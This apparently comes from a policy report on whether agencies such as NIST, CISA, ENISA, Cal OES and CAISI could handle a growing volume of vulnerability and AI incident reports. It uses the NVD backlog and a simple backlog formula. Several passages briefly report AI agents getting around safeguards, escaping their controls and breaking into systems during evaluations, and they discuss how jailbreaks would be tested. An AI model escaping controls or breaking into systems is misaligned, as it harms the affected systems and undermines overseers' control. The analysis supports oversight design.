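The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes the backlog to contracting and budget problems. NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for its analysts. By July 2022, NIST knew that the contractor could not compete for the next contract, because a larger company had bought it and only small businesses were eligible. NIST had no replacement ready when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment nearly stopped.

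CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, but did not renew its support for 2024. NIST's leaders moved extra money to the database more than a month after work had stopped. They awarded a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. The three-month gap between contracts left the database short of trained analysts for nine months.

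In May 2024 NIST said it would clear its backlog of vulnerabilities by the end of September. About 13,000 were waiting at the start of June, and the inspector general calculated that NIST would have to process about 6,200 a month to meet its target. Even with every analyst trained and working on nothing else, it could have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000. A fairly modest shortage of staff was enough to double the backlog, which grew by an average of about 740 a month, roughly a fifth of what NIST was processing each month in 2025.

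NIST tried to prioritise the most urgent vulnerabilities, including those that CISA lists as exploited. The inspector general examined 226 vulnerabilities that CISA added to its list between February 2024 and December 2025 before NIST had analysed them, and found that NIST took longer than one weekday to analyse 34% of them. The inspector general chose the one-day standard. CISA added only about ten of these vulnerabilities a month, so the number of urgent cases can't explain the delays. NIST had told its analysts which cases to prioritise but not how quickly to finish them.

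Ranking was also less reliable than the precise scores made it look. Three of the inspector general's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them assessing each one separately. Their assessments were identical for only eight of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12%. This was a strict test, because each assessment combines eight judgements. Two people who agreed on each judgement 77% of the time would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST also points out that its own analysts get several months of training and that a second person checks their scores.

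### Two agencies doing the same work

In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, which could have reduced NIST's workload. The two agencies used the same contractor but didn't coordinate, and the inspector general found at least 21,000 instances in which both had done the same task on the same vulnerability. The duplication cost NIST only about $200,000, but it took up analysts' time while the backlog grew. NIST was unwilling to use CISA's results until March 2025 because its system could not show which agency had produced them.

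In December 2024, CISA stopped listing the affected products, partly because the lists took so long to prepare. That left NIST as the only federal source. NIST's lawyers argue that the inspector general overlooked laws requiring some of the supposedly duplicate work, such as rating the severity of flaws in open-source software. NIST nevertheless accepted all six recommendations, including one to coordinate with CISA.

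AI reporting could easily repeat this mistake. The federal practices of October 2026 invite developers to report control incidents to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Unless the three agencies agree on who checks a report, they may all ask the developer for the same records and repeat the same tests, or each may assume that another agency is checking it.

NIST also kept its users poorly informed. For at least four months in 2025, its public dashboard showed wrong figures for two important measures of its workload. The inspector general surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the database. Of those who replied, 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST updated them on the backlog, and 75% said they relied on the database less. Because they had signed a complaint, these respondents were probably unhappier than other users, but 80% of them also agreed that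 the database offered data they couldn't get elsewhere.

### NIST stops trying to analyse everything

On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) gave up its goal of analysing every vulnerability. It still lists them all, but its analysts work first on those with the greatest potential for widespread harm. It moved every unprocessed vulnerability published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request analysis of one of these, and it will consider the request as resources allow. It also stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that the submitter has already scored.

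NIST enriched nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The new policy is sensible for public records, since a company can analyse a neglected vulnerability itself or buy the analysis. Setting most reports aside is riskier for an agency that receives them confidentially. If it marks a jailbreak report "Not Scheduled", nobody else knows the report exists, and the agency still has to protect it from thieves.

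### What AI has done to the volume

The inspector general projected in May that the year's total would pass 60,000. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that it had passed 67,000 by mid-September, attributes the growth to AI-assisted research, and cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. By 18 November, disclosures had exceeded 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

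If the two articles count in the same way, the pace of submissions doubled in the autumn, from an average of about 1,800 a week until mid-September to about 3,600 a week over the next nine weeks. At the higher rate, more than 15,000 vulnerabilities arrive in a month, while NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month by the end of 2025. A sudden doubling within one year is consistent with the arrival of much better tools, but AI is not the only cause, because submissions had already more than tripled before most of today's bug-finding models existed.

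NIST hopes AI will also speed up its own work. In August it asked the public how AI could help the database document and respond to vulnerabilities (Nextgov's *NIST wants to outfit the National Vulnerability Database with AI* (2026)). TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reports that NIST asked which tasks AI could take over and which ones people should still review, with answers due by 13 October. A month before that deadline, NIST held a webinar on an AI agent it was developing to enrich records (announced in NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026)).

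Listing affected products looks like the best task to automate first, because it is repetitive and takes analysts more time than anything else. Severity scores may be harder to automate well. When the inspector general's team gave an AI model its scoring test, the results were about as inconsistent as the human specialists'. The team finished its work in April 2026, and newer models may do better. Even so, a researcher can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a government agency has to consult, buy and test first, so the flow of reports will probably speed up before the agency's processing does.

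### How a backlog grows

Removing duplicate reports at intake can prevent a backlog. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports a week and has 40 analysts who can each handle four. They finish 160, so the backlog grows by 40 a week, or 2,080 a year. If half the reports are duplicates that staff can remove at intake, only 100 need analysis and no backlog forms.

The weekly growth is:

R(1 − d) − an

R is the number of reports, d is the share removed as duplicates, a is the number of analysts and n is the number of reports each analyst can handle. A negative result means the agency has time to spare. The table changes one variable at a time.

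| Situation | Reports to analyse each week | Reports the staff can handle | Weekly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Half are duplicates removed at intake | 100 | 160 | None |
| Ten analysts leave | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Each report takes twice as long | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Reports double | 400 | 160 | 240 |

Losing a quarter of the analysts makes the backlog grow twice as fast, and doubling the number of reports makes it grow six times as fast. An agency that is barely keeping up therefore has little protection against a surge like the one in autumn 2026.

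Removing a fifth of the reports as duplicates would stop the backlog growing, so good intake software is a cheap investment. Staff should still record the duplicates. When Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, the coincidence was a reason for urgency, because an attacker could also find a flaw that two teams had found independently.

### How the trigger sets the load

Lawmakers largely determine R when they choose what triggers the duty to report. An agency that had to analyse every published vulnerability would have received more than 100,000 in under eleven months of 2026, while one that received only exploited vulnerabilities would have had far fewer. The 226 exploited vulnerabilities that the inspector general examined exclude any that NIST had analysed before CISA listed them, but even several times that number would be a small fraction of the total. This is a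 strong practical argument for the EU's trigger, which requires evidence of exploitation, over China's, which doesn't.

The same choice matters even more for AI. Under the broad behaviour clause of the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer whose agents got around a safeguard 100 times a day would send 700 reports a week. If each analyst handled four reports a week, the Commerce Department would need 175 analysts for that one company. The department could instead ask for a weekly summary of minor cases and individual reports only for serious ones.

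California has the opposite problem. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in below its threshold. An office that receives almost no reports will have no backlog, but its staff will get little practice before a real emergency.

AI reports are also likely to come in bursts. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, other developers searched their records and found similar incidents within weeks. An agency staffed for an average month would have struggled when its help mattered most, so the receiving agency needs a way to borrow specialists quickly from other agencies or universities.

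### A numbering system hours from losing its money

Agencies can recognise duplicate reports only if everyone uses the same name for a flaw. The CVE programme provides those names for software, and in April 2025 it came within hours of losing its federal funding. MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program* reports that MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the programme for CISA, had warned that a break would damage the programme. CISA then extended the contract by 11 months.

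The programme's funding is now more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Unnamed sources told the outlet that the programme seems to have become a protected line in CISA's budget.

The CVE programme and the vulnerability database both got into trouble over a single contract that nobody had renewed in time. AI has no equally established numbering system for flaws, so two developers could describe the same jailbreak in different words and an agency might not notice that it was the same one. If Congress creates such a system, it should provide several years of funding from the start.

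Congress has not been inclined to do that. In 2024 a House committee approved an earlier bill to bring AI systems into the vulnerability database, seven months after NIST had nearly stopped enriching its entries. According to *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database* (Lawinski, 2024), the bill made the extra work "subject to the availability of funding". Representative Deborah Ross, one of its sponsors, acknowledged that NIST already had serious funding problems and said members were looking for the money.

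### Europe's platform opened on the day of the deadline

The EU gave itself more time to prepare, but ENISA's platform still opened only on 11 September 2026, the day the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty became binding. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page had offered companies a factsheet and user instructions beforehand. But according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA published the platform's address only on 10 September. A manufacturer that discovered an attack that week had to learn the system within the 24-hour reporting deadline.

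ENISA left several features for later. Markovic reports that the platform opened in English only. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, it also lacked a field for when the manufacturer became aware of the vulnerability. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from that moment, so a national team could not tell from the form alone whether a manufacturer had met them and would have to ask the company.

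The platform saves the authorities some work. A manufacturer must coordinate its branches and subsidiaries to send only one report for each event, which spares CSIRTs many duplicates. Different companies can still report the same flaw. If attackers exploited a flaw in another component as common as Log4j, hundreds of manufacturers might report it in the same week, each typing the details into the form by hand.

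ENISA had the platform running when the law required it, and the late opening does not mean that it will work badly. AI lawmakers could avoid a similar rush by starting the reporting duty a set period after the agency has tested its intake system, instead of on a fixed date. They would also need a final deadline so that a slow agency could not delay the law indefinitely.

### Why an AI report takes longer to check

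Few companies train the most capable models, so an agency with a well-chosen reporting trigger may receive a few dozen serious AI reports a year, each of which could take weeks to check.

If a jailbreak reportedly works on 2% of attempts, an analyst has to try it about 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once. Testing it on five companies' models takes about 745 attempts. If a developer then says a new defence has cut the success rate from 2% to 1%, the agency needs roughly 2,300 attempts before the change and 2,300 after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

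Computers can run these attempts cheaply, but someone has to judge the results. A model's apparent instructions for growing a dangerous virus may omit an essential step or include a made-up one. Only a specialist can tell, and for nuclear weapons the specialist also needs a security clearance. Few people have these skills, and an agency might need a biologist one month and an expert in power grids the next, so the agency would do better to keep a small permanent team and arrange in advance to call on other government laboratories.

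Reports about agents that escape their controls require a different kind of work, because the evidence is in the developer's records, which can be enormous. When Anthropic looked for more break-ins by its models, it had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, which would take a person about 85 working years at one minute each. An agency would also have to use AI for such a search, preferably another company's model, in case the developer's model has the fault the agency is looking for.

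The agency also needs access to the model itself, and there are three main ways to get it:

- **Testing through the developer's servers.** This is cheap and keeps the weights where they are, but the developer can see what the agency is testing and has to keep the old version running.
- **A copy of the weights on government computers.** The agency can test in private, but it has to buy powerful hardware and protect something that foreign spies would very much like to steal.
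- **Watching the developer run the tests.** This needs the least equipment, but the agency depends on the developer to set up the tests honestly.

For most reports, the first option should be enough if the law requires developers to preserve the version that failed. The agency could reserve the second for when it suspects the developer is hiding something. Open-weight models are easier because the agency can download a copy without asking.

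### California's emergency office

In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The office knows how to warn people quickly and already runs a cybersecurity centre. The centre's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, sets out developers' duty to send summaries of risks from internal use. The Governor of California (2026) announced in August that the state was expanding the centre's role as its hub for information on cyber threats. This gives the office a reasonable start on receiving reports and issuing warnings. It is much less clear whether its staff could check a developer's claim that a model had not really deceived anyone.

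*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, says California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. It recommends that the state strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law depends on this because it leaves developers to design their own safety practices and the government to verify what they say.

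The later jobs of the guide's contributors are also a small sign of the competition for specialists. Since working on the guide, one has joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

California could reduce the office's workload by relying on federal reports. SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the office accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require developers to report to California. Developers would then have less paperwork, but the state might no longer receive incident reports directly and would depend on the federal government to share them. The office must also report to the governor and the legislature, and it could base those reports only on the information it still received.

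The state may soon ask much more of the office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Officials could not responsibly order a shutdown based only on a form the developer filled in. They would need people who could examine the evidence within hours, including on weekends.

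### The AI Office and CAISI

The EU AI Office began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 with a team of 36, Stan reported, slightly fewer than the 40 analysts in the illustration above. Its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic show that it will follow up a report. But if each serious case took five people six months, the team could handle about 14 a year and do nothing else. That may be enough under the AI Act's narrow trigger. It would not be enough if the EU began to require reports of near misses and had the same team investigate them all.

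In the United States, a federal reporting law would probably depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both main House bills send reports to the Commerce Department, and CAISI is the department's specialist in advanced AI. Developers already share information with it in confidence, including about their models' progress on breaking encryption. The follow-up in that case was weak, because the public advice from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, came late and gave little detail.

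NIST, which houses CAISI, also runs the vulnerability database. CAISI has different staff and a different task, so the database's backlog doesn't prove that CAISI would fail. But NIST had no strategic plan for the database, which it considered part of the nation's cybersecurity infrastructure, and it knew a year and a half in advance that a contract would lapse. Congress could reasonably ask for a staffing plan and a separate budget before it requires anyone to send AI reports to CAISI.

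### Letting the industry share the work

The CVE programme copes with its volume partly by letting software makers and other organisations submit records in a standard form. By August 2025, nearly 80% of participants were including severity scores. NIST worried that companies might understate the severity of their own flaws, but the inspector general found that NIST had produced no evidence of this.

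AI developers could also rank their own reports, but they would have more reason to understate them, because a frank assessment could lead to fines or restrictions on a model worth billions. Random checks would help. If a developer understated ten reports in a year and the agency rechecked each report with a probability of 10%, the agency would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It could then check everything the developer sends.

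An industry clearing house would go further by issuing some of the warnings itself. The largest developers could build one on the information-sharing agreement they made through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models, engineers at those companies can test it the same day on systems they already run. No government agency could match that speed, and the text of the jailbreak would not have to enter a government database.

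The arrangement has two serious limits. It protects only members, so a small company or a foreign developer of open-weight models might never hear of the jailbreak. Members also compete and may not want to reveal an embarrassing failure, especially one in which their own model did the damage. A government could partly fix this by letting developers meet a duty to warn through the clearing house, provided the clearing house also warns affected non-members and regularly gives the agency counts of what it has handled.

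### Licensed outside evaluators

California is preparing to bring in outside evaluators. It has two new laws: SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory at every stage from training to use.

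Such evaluators could do much of the checking that Cal OES would find hardest. They already test advanced models, and several agencies could share one team of biologists instead of each looking for its own. A state could also pay them only when it needs them, which suits reports that come in bursts. But relying on a single evaluator is risky, as the American vulnerability database shows. If the contract lapses or a developer buys the firm, the agency can suddenly lose all its capacity to check reports.

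Evaluators may also have a stake in the result. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models happened during tests that outside organisations had built or run. An evaluator that investigated such a case could be judging its own mistake or a close competitor's. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that writes harsh reports may lose customers. California could avoid much of this by having Cal OES assign the evaluator for each investigation and pay it from a fee charged to all large developers. The office would still need a few specialists of its own to tell when an evaluator has got it wrong.
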